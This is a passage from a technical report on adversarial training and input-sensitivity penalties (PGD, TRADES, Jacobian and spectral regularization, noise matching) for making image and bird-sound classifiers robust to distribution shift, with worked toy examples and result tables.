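$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss that any change $\delta$ within the limit $\varepsilon$ can produce on a picture $x$ with label $y$. The outer minimization finds the weights $\theta$ that minimize the average of these losses. If the highest loss around a picture is low enough, the classifier labels the picture correctly under every allowed change.

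The limit depends on the norm used to measure the change. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to each pixel value separately. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, and an $\ell_1$ limit caps the sum of the absolute changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a search that approximates the inner maximum. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit it works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the picture.
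2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
4. Move any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the weights using the final picture and the original label.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection, one step is $x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$.

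The toy picture again has two features, background brightness $x_1$ and fur redness $x_2$. A classifier computes the score $s = -2x_1 + 4x_2 - 1$ and labels the picture "red squirrel" if the score is positive. For a picture of a red squirrel, the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-s})$. A red squirrel picture at $(0.4, 0.5)$ has a score of 0.2, so it is classified correctly, with a loss of 0.60. The gradient of the loss there is $(0.90, -1.80)$, so brightening the background and making the fur less red both raise the loss.

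Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the step is 0.06, and the attack starts from the picture itself to keep the arithmetic short. The first step leads to $(0.46, 0.44)$, where the score is −0.16 and the loss is 0.78, so the classifier is already wrong. The second step would lead to $(0.52, 0.38)$, which is outside the limit, so the projection moves it back to $(0.50, 0.40)$. The score there is −0.4 and the loss is 0.91. Further steps end at the same corner.

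Next, a gradient step on the altered picture, with a learning rate of 1, updates the weights and gives the new score $-1.70x_1 + 4.24x_2 - 0.40$. The altered picture now scores about 0.44, and since that corner is still the worst allowed point, no change within the limit makes the classifier get this picture wrong any more. But most of the improvement came from raising the constant term, which makes grey squirrels score as redder too. Training on the other pictures has to correct for that.

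This search was easy because a linear score has the same gradient direction everywhere. In a deep network the direction changes from point to point, so PGD takes several small steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test pictures. The searches ended at many different places with very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, although an isolated peak could still exist. Their best network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, correctly classified 46% of pictures under attack. They also found that resisting attacks required much larger networks than classifying clean pictures did.

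### Changing the loss or the limit

The basic method trains only on altered pictures. TRADES, a popular variant, keeps the loss on the clean picture and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and altered outputs:

$$L(f(x),y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

$D$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. In the squirrel example, before the weight update, the probability of "red squirrel" was 0.55 for the clean picture and 0.40 for the altered one. Basic PGD training minimizes the loss on the altered picture, which is 0.91. The TRADES loss is 0.60 for the clean picture plus $\beta$ times 0.045, if $D$ is the usual Kullback–Leibler divergence and the search ends at the same corner. With $\beta = 6$, the total is 0.87. The penalty does not use the label, so if the classifier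 gives both pictures the same wrong probabilities, the penalty is zero and only the clean loss remains.

Virtual adversarial training uses the same kind of penalty but searches without the label, so it can learn from unlabelled pictures, which camera traps produce in large numbers. The difference between the two outputs is at its minimum, zero, when $\delta$ is zero, so the gradient there is also zero. The method therefore starts from a tiny random change and uses the gradient at that point to estimate the direction in which the output changes fastest. The standard version limits the $\ell_2$ size of $\delta$ and needs only one or two such estimates. The risk is that the method smooths the output around wrong answers as readily as around right ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) recounts an earlier argument that extra unlabelled data can reduce the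 conflict between resisting attacks and staying accurate on clean inputs.

Distributionally robust training replaces the limit on each input with a limit on how far the whole distribution may move:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q:\; W(Q,P)\le\rho}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the training distribution, and the Wasserstein distance $W(Q,P)$ is the smallest average distance that examples have to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. If the average limit is 0.1, the search can move ten pictures in a hundred by a distance of 1 and leave the rest unchanged. A limit of 0.1 on each picture would not allow this. In practice, trainers set a penalty $\gamma$ per unit of distance and maximize $L(\theta,x',y) - \gamma\,\|x'-x\|$, or a version with squared distance, for each picture separately. A small penalty permits large moves, which may make the original label wrong.

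Another version leaves the pictures unchanged and varies only the group shares, the weights $q_d$ in the mixture from Koh and colleagues. If the weights can take any values, the inner maximum is the loss on the worst group. This targets subpopulation shift directly, but it requires a group label for every training picture.

### Choosing the settings

The norm determines which changes the network learns to withstand. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a common choice for CIFAR-10, allows a small change to all 3,072 numbers in a picture, with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74. An $\ell_2$ limit allows a large change to a few pixels as long as the rest hardly change. Training with one limit does not guarantee robustness under the other. The norm also affects how much a network relies on backgrounds.

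A larger limit covers more changes but makes the task harder. If a picture of a fox and a picture of a deer are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, some altered picture is within the limit of both, and no classifier can label it correctly for both. In *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) used a theoretical model to compare the best possible classifiers for clean inputs and for inputs under $\ell_\infty$ attack. In the worst case, the gap in clean accuracy grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving a small limit cuts the gap to about a quarter. They add that practical training methods rarely get close to the near-perfect accuracy this result would permit at small limits.

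More steps make the search stronger and training slower. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so ten-step PGD takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training. The steps must also be large enough that together they can reach the edge of the allowed range.

In TRADES, a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on consistency and less on classifying clean images correctly. Wang and Liu (2025), in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, compared four methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit on perturbations.

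| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 82.92% | 50.61% | 46.74% |
| TRADES | 79.67% | 51.91% | 47.62% |
| MART | 77.93% | 53.00% | 46.70% |
| Consistency training | 83.42% | 51.96% | 47.72% |

AutoAttack combines several attacks that need no manual tuning. Compared with basic PGD training, TRADES gained 0.9 points under AutoAttack but lost more than three points of clean accuracy. With an $\ell_2$ limit on the perturbations, TRADES did worse on both, with 83.99% clean accuracy and 65.93% under AutoAttack, against 87.76% and 66.36% for PGD training. So giving up clean accuracy doesn't always improve robustness.

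### How a run goes wrong

Testing with a weak attack can make the wrong method look best. MART, which adds a consistency penalty for images the network misclassifies, had the highest accuracy of the four methods under 20-step PGD but the lowest under the stronger AutoAttack.

Several quick checks can show whether the attack is too weak. More steps and more random starts should hardly lower the accuracy further; if they lower it much, the original search was too short. Accuracy should fall to zero as the limit grows, because a large enough limit lets the search turn every picture into the same grey square. If random noise, or pictures altered to fool a different network, cause more errors than PGD within the same limit, the gradients are pointing the search in the wrong direction.

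Training with a one-step attack on each picture takes much less compute, but it can collapse suddenly. The network learns a loss so sharply curved that the attack overshoots the perturbations that would raise it most. Suppose that the extra loss at distance $t$ along the attack direction is $400\,t(0.1-t)$ and the limit is 0.1. The slope at the start is steep, so the attack takes the full step to $t = 0.1$, where the extra loss is zero, although it is 1 halfway along. In the training log, accuracy under the one-step attack jumps, sometimes above clean accuracy, while accuracy under multi-step PGD drops to almost zero, often within one pass through the data. Running multi-step PGD on a few hundred held-out pictures after every pass would catch this. The usual response is to go back to earlier weights and continue with a random start, a shorter step or more steps.

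A network can also overfit to the altered training pictures. Accuracy under attack then keeps rising on the training set but falls on held-out pictures, often while clean accuracy is still improving, so tracking only clean accuracy won't reveal the problem. Saving the weights that do best under attack on held-out pictures limits this drop, as does averaging the weights over the course of training. Wang and Liu chose which weights to save by accuracy under 20-step PGD and also reported accuracy under AutoAttack, which they didn't use to choose the weights.

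Even successful adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. Ordinary training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 typically gives about 95%, so the 82.92% in the table is about twelve points lower. Larger networks lose less. For PGD training with weight averaging, Wang and Liu list 83.50% clean accuracy and 49.89% under AutoAttack for a small network, and 87.66% and 52.65% for a much larger one.

Wang and Liu found that after PGD training, the output scores changed less on pictures where the attack succeeded than on pictures where it failed. This is unexpected under the usual explanation for the loss, which is that some altered pictures are too hard to learn. The decision boundary seems to be too close to the pictures where the attack succeeded, and training for an even flatter output around them doesn't move it. Wang and Liu therefore added a term that encourages the scores to change evenly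 between the clean picture and the altered one, so that half the alteration produces half the change. This penalizes curvature rather than slope. Adding the term to PGD training raised clean accuracy to 83.20% and accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.00%. The gain is small and doesn't extend to every method, since adding the term to MART lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points.

### Bird songs in the field

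The most encouraging result under a natural shift comes from bird sound classification. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings people made of individual birds, then tested the networks on recordings from microphones left outdoors, which had background noise and overlapping songs. The input is a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other.

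The experiments used two networks with the same type of encoder. ConvNeXt has an ordinary final layer, while AudioProtoPNet compares parts of the recording with typical patterns it has learned for each species. Each network was trained in the ordinary way and with two kinds of adversarial training. Both kinds used a TRADES-style loss and a one-step search for perturbations, which were chosen to raise the classification loss in one kind and to change the representation in the other. The researchers set the perturbation limit, 0.1 on standardized spectrograms, using an eighth set of field recordings, which kept the seven test sets out of tuning.

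The score in the table is mean average precision. It is 1 if, for every species, all the recordings that contain it rank above all those that don't.

| Network | Training | Mean over seven test sets | Lowest of the seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | ordinary | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| ConvNeXt | attacks on the representation | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| ConvNeXt | attacks on the output | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| AudioProtoPNet | ordinary | 0.38 | 0.25 |
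| AudioProtoPNet | attacks on the representation | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| AudioProtoPNet | attacks on the output | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The mean score rose in every case, but the lowest score barely changed. Much of the gain came from a few test sets. Training with attacks on the output raised AudioProtoPNet's score from 0.25 to 0.32 on a set with a lot of background noise, but left it at 0.68 on the set with the highest scores. Gains tended to be larger where the estimated shift was larger, with rank correlations of 0.75 for attacks on the representation and 0.43 for attacks on the output. With only seven test sets, neither correlation would be significant at the usual 5% level.

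The cause of the gain is less clear than the title suggests. The networks did not become robust within the limit used in training. Under ten-step PGD aimed at the output, with half that limit, every network kept less than 1% of its performance. On the recordings used for tuning, training with attacks on the representation raised ConvNeXt's score from 0.47 to about 0.54 at every limit from 0.001 to 0.2. If the gain came from withstanding changes to the input, a two-hundredfold increase in the limit should have affected it. The adversarial recipe also perturbed the network's weights during training, a technique meant to help robustness carry over to new data. Ordinary training lacked this technique, which may account for some of the gain.

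Heinrich and colleagues report better performance on "clean data", by which they mean field recordings that nobody has attacked. These are shifted data in this report's terms, so the gain doesn't show that adversarial training preserved accuracy on unshifted data, though it is still useful to anyone who wants a better bird classifier.

### Backgrounds and other misleading cues

By contrast, adversarial training can make networks rely more on image backgrounds. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) tested twenty adversarially trained networks, covering two sizes of ResNet, two norms and five perturbation limits for each norm. One test used ImageNet-9, which includes images of objects pasted onto backgrounds from either pictures of the same class or random pictures. A larger drop in accuracy from same-class to random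 backgrounds shows that a network relies more on the background. The drop was larger than for an ordinary network of the same size in nine of the ten networks with $\ell_2$ training and five of the ten with $\ell_\infty$ training. The larger ResNet lost 18.9% of its accuracy when trained with the largest $\ell_2$ limit, against 9.7% with ordinary training.

They then fitted new final layers on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which 95% of training birds appear on a matching background, land or water. All ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks when the background didn't match. The encoders stayed fixed, so the difference came from the features that adversarial training produced.

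Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression. For Gaussian inputs and noise, the average loss under attack is

$$c_2\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2 = 1-c_1^2,$$

where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the mean squared error without an attack, and $\|\theta\|_q$ measures the size of the weights. An $\ell_2$ attack calls for the $\ell_2$ norm of the weights, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack for the $\ell_1$ norm. Training therefore accepts some extra error in return for smaller weights, and one way to get smaller weights is to spread them over more features.

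Suppose a model receives one number for an animal's shape and another for its background, and the two are always equal in training. The model can use the shape alone, with weights $(1, 0)$, or both equally, with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$, and make the same predictions. An $\ell_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ moves the first model's output by $\varepsilon$ and the second's by only $0.71\varepsilon$, so $\ell_2$ training favours using the background. If the background value then drops to zero at a new site, the second model's output halves. An $\ell_\infty$ attack moves both outputs by $\varepsilon$, so $\ell_\infty$ training favours neither model. But if the background values are three times as large as the shape values, a model can make the same predictions with a weight of 1/3 on the background alone. The $\ell_\infty$ attack moves that model's output by only $\varepsilon/3$, so $\ell_\infty$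 training also favours using the background.

A misleading cue can make a network more robust to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tinted CIFAR-10 pictures slightly red or green so that the tint helped predict the class. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became more reliable, as long as the test pictures were tinted the same way.

Their evidence from ObjectNet, a set of household photographs with unusual backgrounds, angles and viewpoints, is weaker. Adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction of their ImageNet accuracy there than ordinary networks did, which the researchers attribute to misleading cues. But the adversarially trained networks also had lower clean accuracy, and less accurate networks tend to keep a smaller fraction under shift anyway. The unusual viewpoints could also explain the result. In *Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness*, Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues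 (2021) rendered four 3D objects from 28 camera positions each. For three of the objects, the output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 varied considerably more with the camera angle than that of an ordinary one.

Sietzen and colleagues also tested both networks on pictures with backgrounds chosen to mislead. The ordinary network classified 22.3% correctly and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. The comparison doesn't adjust for clean accuracy, but a score so close to chance is bad even without the comparison.

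### When a misleading cue loses its influence

Adversarial training can also reduce reliance on a misleading cue. In January 2026, Wang and colleagues worked out when this happens for a linear classifier with two features. The core feature always agrees with the label, while the misleading one agrees with probability $\zeta$ in training and half the time in the test. They trained a classifier on clean data, used its gradients to alter the data, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. The theoretical comparison limited the alterations to 0.01 and varied the distance between the two classes along each feature, with class means from 0.5 to 3 on either side of zero. Standard adversarial training, which makes new alterations at every step, gave matching patterns on synthetic data.

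Adversarial training with $\ell_\infty$-bounded perturbations raised accuracy on the balanced test when the misleading cue was only moderately reliable, and when the cue was highly reliable but the core feature separated the classes better. When the cue was highly reliable and separated the classes better than the core feature, training with either $\ell_\infty$- or $\ell_2$-bounded perturbations lowered accuracy. Training with $\ell_2$-bounded perturbations gave no consistent gain in any setting.

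Some arithmetic suggests why. An $\ell_\infty$ alteration of size 0.1 moves both features 0.1 towards the wrong class. If each feature has class means at ±1 and the cue agrees with the label 75% of the time, the cue's average signal is $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$. The alteration removes 20% of that but only 10% of the core feature's signal of 1, so the second classifier should rely less on the cue. If the cue instead agrees 95% of the time and has means at ±3, its average signal is 2.7. The alteration removes only about 4% of that, compared with 10% of the core feature's signal.

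Wang and colleagues measure success by mean accuracy over groups, which can hide a weak group. In their formula for clean data with unit-variance features and class means at ±1, accuracy is $\Phi\big((1\pm\tau)/\sqrt{1+\tau^2}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is the weight on the cue relative to the core feature. The plus sign applies when the cue agrees with the label, and the minus sign when it doesn't. With $\tau = 0.5$, the two accuracies are 91.0% and 67.3%. With $\tau = 0.3$, they are 89.3% and 74.9%. This reduction in $\tau$ raises the mean by three percentage points and the worst group's accuracy by almost eight, but lowers accuracy on a clean training mix with 95% agreement by about one, so a team that looked only at accuracy on that mix would choose $\tau = 0.5$.

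This analysis covers only linear models and synthetic data. In real photographs, it is hard to measure how separable the animal is compared with the clearing behind it, so the conditions are more useful for explaining the existing conflicting results than for predicting new ones.

### From small changes to large shifts

A defence against small changes carries over best to large shifts made up of many small, unrelated changes. Consider a linear score with weights $w$ on $d$ pixel values. The worst change of length $r$ moves the score by $r\|w\|_2$, but a random change of that length typically moves it by only about $r\|w\|_2/\sqrt{d}$. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, $\sqrt{d}$ is about 388, so random noise with a length of 78, or about 0.2 per pixel value, moves the score about as much as a worst-case change with a length of 0.2. Sensor noise is the clearest example, and the noisy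 bird recordings are a plausible one. But tests don't always show this advantage. On ImageNet-C, where only some of the corruptions are noise, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks kept about the same fraction of their accuracy as ordinary ones, and so were less accurate overall.

Dusk is different because it darkens every pixel, so the effects on the score can add up instead of cancelling out. Lowering every pixel value by 0.2 is also more than six times an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255. Exceeding the limit would hardly matter for a linear classifier, since smaller weights reduce the effect of a change of any size. But a deep network's score can change slowly within the limit and sharply just beyond it, so only a test on dark pictures can show whether the training helped.

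There is no good reason to expect adversarial training to help when a shift breaks a cue that the network relies on. A deer in a new clearing no longer has the familiar background, and $\ell_2$ training in particular may have increased the network's reliance on that background. If the ecologists are dealing with a noisier camera, adversarial training is worth trying, preferably with an $\ell_\infty$ limit and compared with training on random noise of the same size, which takes less compute. If they are dealing with new locations, the money is better spent on labelled pictures from more clearings.

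## Penalising sensitivity to input changes

Adversarial training searches for a change to each image that raises the loss, and with ten-step PGD this takes about eleven times as much compute as ordinary training. A sensitivity penalty needs no search because it directly penalises changes in the network's output or representation when the input changes.

For very small changes, the two approaches nearly coincide. In *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, Helland and VanHoudnos (2021) find that, to first order, the worst change to a picture within a limit $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_q$. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the sum of absolute values. The red squirrel at $(0.4, 0.5)$ had a loss of 0.60 and a gradient of $(0.90, -1.80)$, so with a limit of 0.1 the formula predicts a worst loss of $0.60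 + 0.1 \times 2.70 = 0.87$. The attack reached 0.91. The difference comes from curvature, which can be much larger in a deep network, so penalising the slope is not a full substitute for PGD.

### Why noise acts like a Jacobian penalty

The simplest method adds random noise to each training picture and keeps the label. Suppose the entries of the noise $\delta$ are independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and the loss is the squared error. For small $\delta$, output $c$ is approximately

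$$f_c(x+\delta) \approx f_c(x) + J_c\,\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H_c\,\delta,$$

where $J_c$ is row $c$ of the Jacobian and $H_c$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Now put this into the squared error and average over the noise. Terms with a single $\delta$ average to zero. Since $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = \sigma^2 I$, the average of $\|J\delta\|^2$ is $\sigma^2\|J\|_F^2$, where $\|J\|_F^2$, the squared Frobenius norm, is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. To second order, this leaves

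$$\mathbb{E}\|f(x+\delta)-y\|^2 \approx \|f(x)-y\|^2 + \sigma^2\|J\|_F^2 + \sigma^2\sum_c \big(f_c(x)-y_c\big)\operatorname{tr}H_c.$$

The last term depends on the errors $f_c(x)-y_c$. If the network's output for each picture equals the average label for such pictures, the errors cancel on average, leaving only the original loss and a Jacobian penalty of strength $\sigma^2$. Bishop published this equivalence in 1995. For the toy encoder $(3x_1, x_2)$, the Jacobian's squared Frobenius norm is $9 + 1 = 10$, so noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ moves the representation by a mean squared distance of 0.1, and brightness accounts for 0.09 of that.

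Most classifiers train with cross-entropy instead of squared error. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the corresponding penalty, including for noise at the hidden layers, from the Jacobians and the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the final outputs. With two classes and a single score, that second derivative is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Noise training thus penalises the slope about 25 times less around a picture classified with $p = 0.99$ than around one with $p = 0.5$, whereas a direct penalty on the Jacobian of the scores weights both pictures equally.

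The derivation requires noise whose total length is small, and noise that is small at each pixel may not meet this condition. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, noise of 0.1 per pixel value has a length of about 39. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) bounds the approximation error for representations using the third and fourth powers of that length, so the bound is too loose to be informative for large pictures. The difference between training on noisy copies and using a Jacobian penalty can favour noise. The function $50x^2$ has no slope at zero, so a Jacobian penalty there is zero. But noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ produces a mean squared change of $7500\,\sigma^4 = 12$, so training on noisy copies does penalise the function's increase around that point.

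### Penalizing the Jacobian directly

In *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019) add $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|J(x)\|_F^2$, averaged over a batch of pictures, to the training loss. Computing this penalty exactly takes one backward pass per class, or a thousand for ImageNet, so they use a random estimate. They draw a random unit vector $v$ in the space of scores, compute the gradient of $v \cdot f(x)$ with respect to the picture, and multiply its squared length by the number of classes $C$.

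The toy Jacobian shows why this works. If $v = (\cos a, \sin a)$, the squared length of the gradient is $9\cos^2 a + \sin^2 a$. This averages 5 over all angles, and multiplying by $C = 2$ gives the correct value of 10. A single draw can give anything from 2 to 18, but the errors largely cancel across a batch. With batches of 100 handwritten digits, using one draw per picture produced networks almost identical to those trained with the exact penalty. Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual, and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

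On the full digit training set, the penalty reduced the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1. Clean accuracy was 99.0% with the penalty and 98.9% without it. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights reduced the norm only to 4.6. Hoffman and colleagues also report better resistance to random noise and attacks, though neither is a natural shift.

*Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) found that penalising the Jacobian of the scores works somewhat better than penalising the Jacobian of the probabilities. A likely reason is that probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so a network can reduce their slope just by becoming more confident. The paper also found that using a random projection of the Jacobian instead of calculating it in full does not reduce accuracy.

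The random direction can be in the space of pictures instead. If $u$ is Gaussian noise with unit variance, the average of $\|Ju\|^2$ is again $\|J\|_F^2$. The difference between the outputs for $x + \epsilon u$ and $x$, divided by a small $\epsilon$, approximates $Ju$. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) makes $u$ perpendicular to the picture $x$, so the penalty ignores changes that only scale all the pixel values by the same factor.

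### Limiting the layers

Another approach is to limit how much each layer can stretch its input. The top singular value of a weight matrix $W$, written $\sigma_{\max}(W)$, is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. If the nonlinear functions between layers never increase distances, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most the product of the layers' top singular values.

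Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, apply this to the encoder alone, because users of a pretrained encoder often replace its final layer. They start from a guarantee like the one for the whole classifier. If class $c$ leads class $k$ by $m$, then no change to the picture can make $k$ win unless its length is at least

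$$\frac{m}{\|w_c - w_k\|\,K_h},$$

where $K_h$ is the largest Jacobian norm of the encoder near the picture. Searching the neighbourhood for $K_h$ would be expensive, so they use the Jacobian at the picture itself, bound it by the product of the layers' singular values, and finally penalize the sum of the squares, $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\sum_l \sigma_{\max}^2(W_l)$, over every layer except the last.

Power iteration finds the top singular value with little computation. It multiplies a vector by $W$ and then by $W^\top$, rescales it to length 1, and repeats until the vector points in the direction that $W$ stretches most. The weights change slowly during training, so the previous vector is a good starting point, and Yang and colleagues sometimes run only one iteration for every ten weight updates.

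They compared this with an older penalty that includes the final layer. On a toy task with four points, the older penalty mostly shrank the final layer's weights and hardly moved the decision boundary. On handwritten digits, leaving the final layer out of the penalty reduced clean accuracy less and increased the distance to the nearest successful attack more. When they discarded the final layer and fitted a new one without a penalty, the classifier was still harder to attack, and its clean accuracy did not fall.

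Multiplying the layer limits together can greatly overestimate the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies two features by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the bound is 100. The penalty would shrink both large weights even though the combined function is already smooth. Like any global bound, this one also doesn't depend on where real photographs lie.

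### Matching a picture with its noisy copy

Encoder matching runs an image and a noisy copy through the encoder and penalizes the squared distance between the two representations, $\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|^2$. For small noise, the average penalty is about $\sigma^2\|J_h\|_F^2$, by the same argument as before. Computing it takes one extra forward and backward pass through the encoder and, like virtual adversarial training, requires no label.

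With the toy encoder and the final weights $(0, 1)$, a penalty on the output does not constrain the brightness feature, because the final layer gives it zero weight. Encoder matching does constrain it, which is useful if the ecologists also search an index of old pictures by their representations.

When $\delta$ is the kind of change that occurs in use, Rajput calls the mean squared distance "deployment drift". It differs from the representational drift that retraining causes, because the weights are fixed. He proves that if the final layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$, the mean squared change in its output is at most $L^2$ times the deployment drift. The condition on $L$ is essential, because rescaling the features can shrink the matching penalty without changing any decision. Rajput's main measure of sensitivity accounts for scale by dividing the squared movement at each layer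 by the mean squared length of that layer's features.

### Choosing the strength

A penalty that is too strong pushes the encoder towards giving every picture the same representation. Hoffman and colleagues chose $\lambda = 0.01$ by looking at clean accuracy and accuracy under white noise, so their white-noise results don't show how the model handles an unfamiliar shift. This value doesn't transfer to other projects, because the right $\lambda$ depends on how the inputs are scaled. Storing pixel values from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 multiplies the squared Jacobian by 65,025.

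Rajput instead caps the penalty as a multiple of the task loss. With a cap of 0.3, the penalty makes up at most $0.3/1.3$, or 23%, of the total loss. This keeps the penalty from dominating the loss, but doesn't determine the best penalty strength. His experiment on predicting molecular properties illustrates the choice of strength. The test noise shifts each atom's coordinates by 0.20 ångströms (Å), and performance is measured by average error, so lower is better.

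| Training noise | Error on clean inputs | Error on noisy inputs |
|---|---|---|
| none | 25.08 | 52.13 |
| 0.01 Å | 24.92 | 47.42 |
| 0.15 Å | 25.69 | 41.54 |

The weaker noise slightly improved results on both clean and noisy inputs, while the stronger noise did much better on noisy inputs and slightly worse on clean ones. *Variational Kernel Design for Internal Noise* (2026) multiplies features inside the network by random factors. On seven ImageNet-C corruptions, this reduced the average gap between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 0.105 to 0.056, but accuracy collapsed when the noise strength reached 0.27.

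The ecologists could reasonably try penalty strengths a factor of three or ten apart, discard any that reduce clean accuracy more than they can accept, and choose among the rest by accuracy on the shifts reserved for tuning.

### All directions or only some

The methods so far mostly smooth in every direction. But if only brightness changes at the camera site, smoothing the response to fur colour is wasteful and may remove information that separates the species. Rajput's single-author preprint is about when it is worth choosing which directions to smooth.

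Suppose that use changes a picture by a random amount $\Delta$ without changing its correct label. The matrix $\Sigma_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{E}[\Delta\Delta^\top]$ records which directions move and by how much. The training penalty has its own matrix $\Sigma'$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{tr}\big(J_h(x)^\top J_h(x)\,\Sigma'\big)\big].$$

If $\Sigma'$ is the identity, the penalty is the ordinary Jacobian penalty. If $\Sigma' = \Sigma_{\text{task}}$, it matches the input changes that occur in use. This version is no harder to compute, because drawing noise with second moment $\Sigma'$ and applying encoder matching gives the same penalty to second order. $\Sigma'$ could also be built from the directions in which pictures drift over a season.

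The theorem concerns a simple linear setting. The encoder is $h(x) = Wx + b$, the final layer is fixed, and the task loss is replaced by $\tfrac12\|W - V\|_F^2$, the squared distance from a target matrix $V$. For one row $w$ of $W$ and the matching row $v$ of $V$, training minimizes $\tfrac12\|w-v\|^2 + \lambda\,w^\top\Sigma' w$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = (I + 2\lambda\Sigma')^{-1}v,$$

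and the remaining deployment drift is $w^\top\Sigma_{\text{task}}\,w$. The coverage theorem states that, as $\lambda$ grows without limit, the remaining drift goes to zero for every $v$ in the span of the directions that move if and only if $\Sigma'$ penalizes that whole span. With full coverage, drift falls in proportion to $1/\lambda^2$. If the penalty misses part of the span, there is some $v$ whose drift never falls below a positive floor, however strong the penalty.

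Suppose there are two directions, brightness and redness, and only brightness changes during use, with a mean squared change of 1. Let the target be $v = (1, 1)$, so the initial drift is 1. The penalty weights on the two directions sum to 2. If the weight on brightness is $\mu$, the remaining drift is $1/(1+2\lambda\mu)^2$.

| Penalty on brightness and redness | Drift at $\lambda = 1$ | Drift at $\lambda = 10$ | Encoder weights at $\lambda = 1$ |
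|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (even) | 0.111 | 0.0023 | (0.33, 0.33) |
| 2 and 0 (matched) | 0.04 | 0.0006 | (0.2, 1) |
| 0 and 2 (wrong direction) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0.2) |

As $\lambda$ grows, the even penalty leaves at most four times as much drift as the matched one, but the penalty on the wrong direction never helps. Rajput concludes that an even penalty should be the default when nobody knows which directions will move.

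That conclusion looks weaker given the encoder weights. The even penalty only rescales them, dividing both by three. A final layer that multiplied the feature by three would restore the original scores exactly, along with their sensitivity to brightness. The theorem excludes this by holding the final layer fixed, but ordinary training can change that layer. The matched penalty makes redness five times as influential as brightness, which rescaling can't undo. So in this setting, the proof that an even penalty reduces drift gives no reason to expect better classification. A real task loss increases more under some changes to the weights than others, so an even penalty could still do more than rescale, but establishing that would take experiments.

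To find which directions to penalize, the ecologists could mount the old and new cameras side by side, photograph the same scenes and average the outer products of the differences. If they wanted to penalize only the leading $r$ directions, Rajput advises checking that the matrix's $r$th eigenvalue is clearly larger than the next one. If the two are nearly equal, the data don't single out any particular set of $r$ directions. He also notes that if brightness helps to predict the species, the most accurate classifier will use it and so remain sensitive to it, whichever directions are penalized.

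### The Matching Principle in trained networks

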